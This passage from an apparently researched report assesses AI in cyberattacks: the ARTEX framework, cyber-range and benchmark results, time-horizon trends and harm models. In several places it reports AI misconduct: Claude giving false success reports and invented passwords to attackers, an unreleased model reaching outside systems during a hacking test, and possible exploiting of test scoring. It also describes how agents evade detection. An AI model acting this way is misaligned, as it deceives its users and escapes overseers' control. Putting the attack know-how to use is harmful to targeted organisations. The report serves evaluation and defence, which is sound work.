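Other programmers had made their own versions, called forks, which they could change and publish without Li's help. The FBI also found archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Greig reports that at least one Chinese company sells access to a version. According to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026), one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in, so some people who downloaded ARTEX to attack others may have put their own computers at risk.

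Researchers have tried to measure ARTEX's spread by counting its consoles, the control pages used to run the framework, which some users leave open to the internet. The security company Censys had found more than 1,600 by early November. Arete was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses "potentially hosting" ARTEX. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 consoles in data collected between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after Li removed the code.

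These numbers measure different things, so the increase from one to the next is weak evidence of rapid growth. Censys counted consoles that it could identify as exposed, Arete included addresses that might not be running ARTEX, and the largest figure covers almost six months. A hacker who moved to a new rented server every week for six weeks could add six consoles to a cumulative count but only one to a count made on a single day.

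Not every console belongs to an attacker, because security researchers run ARTEX to study it and companies run it to test their own networks. All the counts also miss consoles behind firewalls or on private networks, where a careful intelligence service would probably put them, so the most dangerous users may be the least likely to be counted. The number of attackers could therefore be higher or lower than the number of exposed consoles.

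The 7,596 later consoles show that ARTEX was still in use after October. They are weaker evidence that its use grew, because researchers may have searched harder for consoles once ARTEX was in the news.

### Speed at the cost of stealth

CISA concluded that frameworks like ARTEX let hackers work faster and attack more organisations, but do not change their methods or the vulnerabilities they exploit. Microsoft reached the same conclusion about ARTEX. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Swiss, Italian and German authorities also described familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. These bodies probably read one another's warnings, so their conclusions are not fully independent, but they can learn from different victims.

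An attack can be a serious problem even if it uses no new techniques. The FBI found that ARTEX is good at breaking into neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services that companies have half forgotten. Skilled hackers could always have broken into these systems, but they rarely had time to examine them all. Suppose that one neglected system in 200 has a flaw that lets an intruder in. A team that examines 20 systems a week will find such a flaw about once every ten weeks, while AI agents that use the same methods to examine 2,000 a week will find about ten every week.

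This speed makes ARTEX easier for security systems to detect, because it sends many varied requests in a short time and by default does nothing to hide them. Constantin quotes Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that specialises in offensive hacking, as saying that users are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. Lin knows the field well but also has a commercial reason to think little of a free tool.

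Noise from an attack only helps defenders who can act on it in time. An alarm five minutes into a three-hour attack does not help stop it if the only person who can respond is asleep. The FBI therefore advises organisations to have software cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to let staff review the decision afterwards. Ordinary defences can also work. In activity the FBI described in November, security software on victims' computers blocked ARTEX users from moving to the servers that control a network's accounts.

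This trade-off suits thieves better than spies who, like UNC6508, want to read a victim's email for months. But spies can also have reasons to accept the noise. Some secrets only need to be stolen once, and a state with hundreds of targets may not mind losing access to many of them. When defenders learn to recognise a free public tool, the hackers have not lost expensive malware of their own, and the tool does not reveal who they are.

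ARTEX users can also reduce the noise. Microsoft warns that they change their internet addresses and other identifying details to avoid simple detection systems. Amazon executives said attackers can blend in even when the tools leave recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*). For instance, a hacker who logs in with stolen credentials can look much like an ordinary user. State hackers could use ARTEX to get in and then continue slowly by hand. Investigators are most likely to find the noisiest attacks, so the known cases may make ARTEX seem noisier than it is when experts use it.

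It is less clear how much ARTEX helps beginners. The FBI says it lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once, and ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) makes a similar claim. This is believable because ARTEX is designed so that a user can state a goal without knowing the commands. But Salt Typhoon and Storm-0940 are not beginners, so their attacks can't confirm it.

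Companies that help victims of cyberattacks told Reuters in late November that they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, according to Greig. The increase is consistent with frameworks like ARTEX letting hackers attack more organisations, but nobody has published figures that separate their effect from other causes, such as a rise in ordinary crime or greater willingness to call for help.

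The finding that these frameworks bring no new techniques may not hold for long. Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had apparently used Cairn, a similar framework, to discover a zero-day vulnerability while breaking into universities in Asia. Like Cairn, ARTEX depends on the model its user connects, so the attacks of 2026 are a poor guide to what it could do with a much better model.

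## Controlled tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks

Finding out what ARTEX could do with a better model requires testing that model. In a controlled test, researchers choose the task, record every step and know whether the model succeeded, which outsiders can rarely tell in a real intrusion. They can also give the same task to an older model or a person and compare the results. But a test is informative only if it resembles a real attack in the ways that matter and is hard enough that the best models sometimes fail, and few tests now meet both conditions.

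### Security puzzles

Hackers train on "capture the flag" puzzles. Each puzzle is a small program or website with a flaw, and whoever exploits the flaw can read a hidden piece of text called the flag. Scoring a model is simple because it either produces the flag or doesn't.

*Cybench* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University, tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. Many puzzles were too hard, so the researchers also broke each one into smaller steps to see how far a model could get. Less than two years later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum. Cybench can therefore no longer rank the strongest models.

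The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, uses its own puzzles at four levels of difficulty. No model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at them. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, enough to fill several hundred novels.

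A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. AISI reports the average over all attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has given a model credit for a puzzle if any of 12 attempts succeeded. A model with a 20 per cent chance on each attempt would then get credit about 93 per cent of the time. This rule suits an attacker who can retry freely, but not one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

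Newer models have also reached maximum scores in other puzzle collections. The security company Irregular tests models on challenges that each require one skill. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model scored 100 per cent on network attacks and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, it scored 52 per cent, up from 51. Two models are too few to show that progress on evasion has stalled, but long-term espionage depends more on evasion than on the other two skills.

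### Exploiting flaws in real software

Some tests use puzzles designed to have a solution, usually in a small program. Others use vulnerabilities found in real software.

*CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 vulnerabilities in web applications, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity in a US government database. The researchers run an isolated copy of each flawed application, and the model succeeds if it causes any of eight kinds of harm, such as reading files it shouldn't be able to reach. The model gets a description of the flaw in the easier version of the test, but has to find the flaw itself in the harder one.

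Models solved roughly 10 per cent of these tasks in March 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex solved 90 per cent in February 2026, according to results collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks, and auditors later found problems with the original scoring, which the test's makers have since revised. Both sets of results came from the original version, so the faulty scoring can't easily explain the whole rise, unless newer models are better at exploiting mistakes in the test.

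*CyberGym* (2025) is much larger, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives the unfixed code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it, usually by making the program crash. The researchers run the input on the software before and after the official fix. If only the unfixed version crashes, the model probably triggered the right flaw. To break in, an attacker would still have to turn the crash into control of the machine.

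*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to the full process of finding a vulnerability, proving that it is real and writing a fix. A model that scored well on its 920 tasks would be useful to defenders as well as attackers.

| Test | Flaws | What counts as success | Recent result | Can it still rank the best models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CVE-Bench*, original version | 40 in web applications | Any one of eight kinds of harm | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex, 34 tasks) | Barely |
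| *CyberGym* | 1,507 in open-source projects | A crash that the official fix prevents | Near the practical maximum (Mythos Preview) | No |
| SCONE-Bench | 405 programs that hold cryptocurrency | Finding and exploiting a flaw | 100% (Mythos Preview) | No |
| ExploitBench | 41 in a web browser's JavaScript engine | Points for 16 levels of control | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) | No |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt | Flaws from the previous three months | As above | 39.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
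| ExploitGym | 898 in browsers, Linux and other programs | Running code of the attacker's choice | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |

The table gives two scores for ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI rebuilt the test with recent vulnerabilities because the original no longer distinguished between models, and the score fell from 100 to 39 per cent. The models' training data may have described the older flaws, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Either way, the perfect score greatly overstates how well the model would do against a recently disclosed flaw.

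ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of its 898 flaws allow an attacker to run code at all. If GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4 per cent is a share of all 898, the model exploited between 61 and 71 per cent of the flaws that could be exploited.

When a model finds a flaw that was already public, testers can never be fully sure whether it discovered the flaw or remembered it. Unpublished flaws can settle the question, because a model cannot have memorised a vulnerability that nobody had published. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself.

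### How big a step was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it was much better than earlier models at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and had caused no disaster. Epoch AI examined finding and exploiting vulnerabilities separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

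It combined about 15 tests of exploitation into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

The sceptics had a point, because some of the scores they cited came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Other scores came from tests on which both models were near the maximum, so the models could score alike and still differ a lot in ability. Harder tests such as ExploitGym later showed the difference between them.

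Models' ability to discover vulnerabilities is harder to judge, because the best models had already mastered every test of it that Epoch AI found. Epoch AI instead looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations had disclosed. In April the number was 142 per cent above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262 per cent above.

The organisations were also searching much harder, which may explain some of that increase. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models. Companies that examine three times as much code might find three times as many flaws, even with a model that is no better than the last one.

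There is some evidence that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE showed that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found flaws "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

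Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks wrote that models of this class did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgements of which flaws were serious. If the share of genuine reports rose from one in ten to eight in ten, the number a specialist had to check to find each real flaw would fall from ten to just over one, on average. The time saved would help an attacker with few experts as much as it would help a defender.

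Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was a smaller improvement. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whether a model can complete a whole attack, it finished 36.7 per cent of its runs, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Solving a single task is much easier than completing an intrusion. A model with a 73 per cent chance of solving each task, and no retries, would complete an attack of ten consecutive tasks only about 4 per cent of the time. Real agents can retry, so their success rate could be much higher. Researchers use cyber ranges to measure it.

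AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a small company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from the first survey to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI lets each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and counts the steps it completes. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

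AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished in three. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of improvement.

Cooling Tower, a range that simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed the attack, while the later version completed it three times in ten. AISI noted that the earlier failures were little evidence of how well the model could attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

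AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing a model used, with no sign of levelling off, so going from ten million tokens to 100 million helps about as much as going from one million to ten million. An attacker can therefore get better results by spending more, but each further gain of the same size costs about ten times as much as the one before. Governments can afford this more easily than most criminals.

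AISI deliberately left a route for the attacker to find in both ranges, but not in its next one, Zero Energy. AISI built Zero Energy with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to simulate the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it.

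GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Even that rate would be remarkable, because no model had beaten this range before.

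*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its five-hour figure from the model's best run, which cost about $50 in computing. The model's median cost was about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models always succeed on Zero Energy, so only cost and speed now separate them on that test. AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

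Thesis9 also reports that the models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. In 2025, investigators could say that agents mostly ran ordinary tools quickly. This result is evidence that the best models can now do more, at least when nobody is trying to stop them.

The models had some advantages. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an intruder would be after first breaking in. However, they had no passwords or internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network takes less searching, but it also has fewer machines that someone might have left unprotected.

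AISI and Irregular seem to disagree about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But AISI concluded that its own results supported OpenAI's decision to put the model in the company's highest risk category for hacking, which includes the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Both could be right, because "hardened" has no agreed measure. Zero Energy had stronger protection than earlier ranges, but Irregular's toughest targets may have had more, and the configuration mistake made Zero Energy easier than intended.

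### People with and without AI

Researchers can measure how much AI helps human attackers by giving the same tasks to people with AI and people without it. The difference in their results is a direct estimate of this help, called uplift. None of the other tests provides such an estimate, including those in which a model works alone on a cyber range.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial by RAND, an American research institute. The participants included complete beginners and people with technical skills, some with a background in security. Even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, hardly anyone solved the harder puzzles. The uplift was not statistically significant, meaning a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. The chatbots may still have helped, but any benefit was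 too small or too uneven for the trial to detect.

In 2026, the RAND researchers gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, the agent that GTG-1002 had used, running newer models. It solved each puzzle in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in mostly when a process got stuck.

The contrast is striking, and the likeliest explanation is that an agent carries out the steps that a chatbot only describes.

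In the second study, however, the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of giving it to beginners, and they had no comparison group. A beginner might misunderstand what the agent has achieved, or believe false reports of success like those Claude sometimes gave GTG-1002. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target. Any puzzle solved this way would make the model that solved it look more capable than it was.

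Neither study included the kind of people who work for an intelligence service, and AI may help them differently. Suppose AI raises beginners' success rate from 5 to 60 per cent, and experts' from 80 to 90 per cent while cutting the time experts need by two thirds. Experts could then attack about three times as many targets in the same time, and would still succeed more often than beginners. A trial that counted only successes would miss this gain in speed and show a much larger benefit for beginners than for experts.

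Human skill still seems to matter, even with the best models. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 found that results depended on how well people directed the models and checked their findings. That report dates from May, before the Astra models solved Zero Energy on their own. Human skill may still matter in attacks on real networks, where somebody has to decide what is worth attacking.

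### Time horizons

Puzzles, software flaws and ranges are scored differently, which makes it hard to measure progress over several years. One solution is to convert scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

Researchers first time people on many tasks, or ask experts to estimate the times. They then run the model on the same tasks and draw a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of human time. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to 20. A common form of the curve is

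p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person would need, h is the horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50 per cent.

A model with a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1 completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. If the researchers had set the threshold at 80 per cent reliability instead of 50, the same model would have a horizon of one hour. The model may finish a four-hour task in minutes, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for four hours.

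METR, the non-profit that developed this method, works mostly with software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year, so if a model can do a two-hour task today, a model a year later could do a 20-hour one.

That rate should not be applied directly to hacking, for which researchers have made separate estimates.

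| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | About 10 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | About 5.9 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | About 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | About 4.3 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | Hacking | About 5 months | About 5.3 times |

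AISI's 4.7 months is the shortest doubling time among the estimates for hacking, and even that is probably out of date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the trend predicted, but AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump, because its tasks had become too easy. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires tasks that the model fails. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, including the longest, a 12-hour task, on every attempt.

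AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, one fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without the limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the horizons are much shorter than an attacker with a normal token budget would get.

A study by the AI safety company Lyptus Research shows how much a model's token budget matters. Ten security professionals took part, and the best models had a time horizon of about three hours with two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers gave it ten million tokens for the tasks it had failed. Part of the rise may come from having a second try, since the model retried only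 those tasks.

Horizons from different studies are not comparable, even when their doubling times are similar. In June 2025, *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) gave the first estimate for hacking, which was six minutes for the best models. Lyptus estimated three hours, 30 times as long, for models released about eight months later. If both numbers belonged to one trend, the horizon would have doubled roughly every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. The gap more likely comes from differences in the studies' tasks, budgets and human completion times.

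Human completion times are a weak point in all of this work. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. METR (2026) had measured times for only five of its 31 software tasks of eight hours or more, and warned that its trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. AISI did check whether its result depended on any single model, and found that leaving out one model at a time kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

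A more fundamental objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from test scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

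Those data concern research, and this may be less of a problem in hacking. A program can check at once whether a stolen password works, whereas it may take weeks to learn whether a research idea was any good. But success is also hard to check in much of espionage, where a spy gets no automatic confirmation of having found the right document.

### Why a score can be too high or too low

The most important omission from these tests is an active defender. AISI's first ranges had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching. An agent in such a range can try a hundred doubtful steps without penalty. On a real network, if each step had a 1 per cent chance of alerting someone, the agent would have about a 37 per cent chance of taking all hundred unnoticed.

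AISI and RAND both want tests with active defenders. Such tests are expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill, so a single score would mean less. They would also need to include defenders who use AI. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone don't measure how AI helps defenders.

Tests also leave out the choice of target. AISI gives the model a goal and a network, while a spy has to work out which ministry has information on gas prices, and a wrong choice wastes all the later work. Tests also don't measure whether a model can sustain a long operation. UNC6508 spent more than a year inside research networks, while the tests of Mythos Preview and Astra lasted hours or days. A year-long test would be possible, but the model would be obsolete by the end.

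Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI measured its time horizons using simple software to connect models to their tools, and the same models might do much more with a well-designed attack framework. AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A state-linked group can also use stolen passwords, its own zero-days and people who take over when the agent gets stuck, none of which the tests supply.

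AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off, so someone using the public version would face refusals and monitoring that were absent from the test. A hacker running an open-weight model privately would avoid monitoring but have a weaker model. In the Lyptus study, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Horizons in the study also doubled every 5.7 months, so GLM-5's was about half as long as the closed models'. If the same gap applied to attacks on whole networks, a model able to solve Zero Energy could be running on private computers by the middle of 2027. However, the gap was estimated from one open-weight model and much shorter tasks.

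## From test scores to estimates of harm

A model that can solve every cyber range does no harm until somebody uses it against a real target. The harm then depends on how many groups use it, how often they attack, how well their targets defend themselves and how much those targets could lose. Test scores are mostly evidence about the attackers' chance of success, so anyone estimating harm needs other sources for the remaining numbers.

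### A basic formula

Expected harm can be written as a product:

H = N × A × P × D

H is the expected harm in a year, N is the number of groups, A is the number of attempts each group makes, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a success.

In an invented example, ten groups make 20 attempts each a year, and 5 per cent succeed, which produces ten breaches. The groups then adopt AI agents and make three times as many attempts, but they prepare each one less carefully and the success rate falls to 4 per cent. Their 600 attempts now produce 24 breaches. If defenders then halve the success rate to 2 per cent, the number of breaches falls to 12, only two more than before the groups used AI.

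The damage from each breach can change too. Suppose a breach originally cost $1 million on average, but the agents mostly get into smaller organisations, where the average is $400,000. The 12 breaches then cost $4.8 million in total, less than half the original $10 million.

Because the formula multiplies its parts, it multiplies their errors. If each of the four numbers could be twice too high or half what it should be, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction. The average loss can also depend mostly on one rare disaster. If 99 breaches cost $100,000 each and the hundredth costs $1 billion, the average is about $10 million. An analyst who had seen only the first 99 would estimate $100,000.

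### Google DeepMind: which steps cost attackers the most?

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months, which has kept many groups from trying. The paper proposes tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, just as economists measure inflation by pricing a basket of ordinary goods.

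To decide which attacks to include, they studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of real incidents. They chose seven types, including phishing, malware, zero-day attacks and floods of traffic that knock a service offline.

They then looked for bottlenecks, the phases that use up most of an attacker's resources. Ten of Google's offensive security experts examined 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, such as the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days a Google specialist of average skill would need to repeat it without AI, and how much the equipment would cost. The researchers priced the specialist's time at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

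| Phase | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing malware and exploits | 35.9% | 9 |
| Surveying the target | 19.2% | 7 |
| Achieving the goal, such as stealing data | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivering the malware | 8.3% | 4 |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installing it | 3.2% | 2 |

These shares limit how much an attacker can save. If AI prepared all the malware and exploits for free, the average attack would cost about 36 per cent less, and the same budget would pay for roughly 1.6 attacks instead of one. Free installation would save only 3 per cent. A model that scores well on a cheap step may therefore do little to lower the cost of an attack, so it makes sense to test models on the expensive steps.

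Rodriguez and colleagues did this with 50 unpublished puzzles from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, solved 11 of them. It did best on avoiding detection, at 40 per cent, and worst on exploiting vulnerabilities, at about 6 per cent. The researchers concluded that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. The score is long out of date, and the pattern has reversed. In Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra, exploitation was among the model's strongest skills and evasion its weakest. A defender who had set priorities by the 2025 results would have focused too much on evasion and too little on exploitation.

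The framework is weakest where it connects puzzles to costs. Rodriguez and colleagues planned to score each model by how much it reduced an attacker's costs, but instead published the share of puzzles each model solved. A model that solves 40 per cent of the puzzles about evasion does not necessarily make evasion 40 per cent cheaper. To find out how much the model saves, someone would have to time hackers doing the same work with and without it.

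The cost estimates are also rough. No more than two experts gave estimates for any one attack, and repeating a famous attack is easier than inventing it. SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000. Price may matter less to a government than to a criminal. An intelligence service can usually come up with another $200,000 but may not find another good exploit writer, so the days saved are probably more informative than the money saved.

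### SaferAI: nine scenarios priced in dollars

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm itself. Nine of the 20 authors, including Murray, did the work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. The team applied the four-part formula to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they first estimated the annual damage without AI, using reports of past attacks and advice from specialists.

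They divided the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE's catalogue:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the attackers have completed the one before it. Small improvements across several steps can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. In an invented attack with four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, the attackers succeed about 6 per cent of the time. If AI raises one step to 90 per cent, they succeed about 11 per cent of the time. If it raises all four to 90 per cent, they succeed about 66 per cent of the time.

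The researchers next linked test scores to the formula. They took puzzles from *Cybench* and tasks from BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. They asked experts how each part of the formula would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task. Each expert gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence, discussed the answers with the others and then estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of total harm. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

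This takes a lot of experts' time. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and a human specialist checked the model's answers for implausible values.

AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and a model that could do every task in both tests increased it further. *Cybench* scores have since approached the maximum, so the higher estimates probably describe today's attackers better. With 2025 models, expected harm increased most for phishing by amateurs.

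No single part of the formula explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per group was never the most important part, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to hold attackers back. That expectation looks doubtful after 2026. CISA and Microsoft concluded that frameworks such as ARTEX mainly let hackers work faster and attack more organisations, though neither measured the other parts of the formula.

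The strangest result concerns espionage. For the most capable states, the estimated harm fell when attackers used 2025 models. The simulated experts thought that AI tools would get in the way of skilled operators and sometimes mislead them. This does happen, since GTG-1002's operators had to deal with Claude's invented passwords. But Murray and colleagues think the fall also has a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of attacks, they used a distribution whose average is

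average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the low, most likely and high estimates without AI are 1, 10 and 100 attacks a year, which gives an average of 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes no difference keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 8 and 14. The average then falls by more than half, to about 10, although the expert predicted no change. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI made state espionage less harmful.

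Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with real ones for the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group is more accurate, but if the human experts are, the estimates for the other eight scenarios could be far too low.

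The method's weakest assumption is that puzzle scores can predict damage. Neither test measures how well a model deceives people, yet the largest increase was in phishing, which depends on deception. That estimate must rest mainly on what the simulated experts already believed about phishing. The researchers also assumed that attackers could use a model without effective safeguards and that defenders would not respond, and both assumptions raise the estimates. They did not model rare, extreme losses separately, which may lower the estimates.

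Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They hope that publishing numbers will show experts precisely where they disagree. Comparing human and simulated experts has already shown one disagreement, over how many attacks there will be, although the two groups agreed on how likely an attack is to work.

### The companies' thresholds

AI companies usually avoid estimating harm. They define a dangerous level of capability and promise extra safeguards if a model reaches it. Murray and colleagues object that without measuring the risk, a company cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

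OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels for hacking capability, High and Critical. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) includes a reassurance that a defended network would catch the activity in question "pretty easily". Eight months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was still testing.

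Later that August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a hacking test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Its *Path to Astra* explains that the rating means the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover zero-days and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction.

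A Critical rating does not stop OpenAI from releasing a model. It released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical, with stronger safeguards. In November it gave selected customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for security work. OpenAI also rates that model Critical, though it rated the previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

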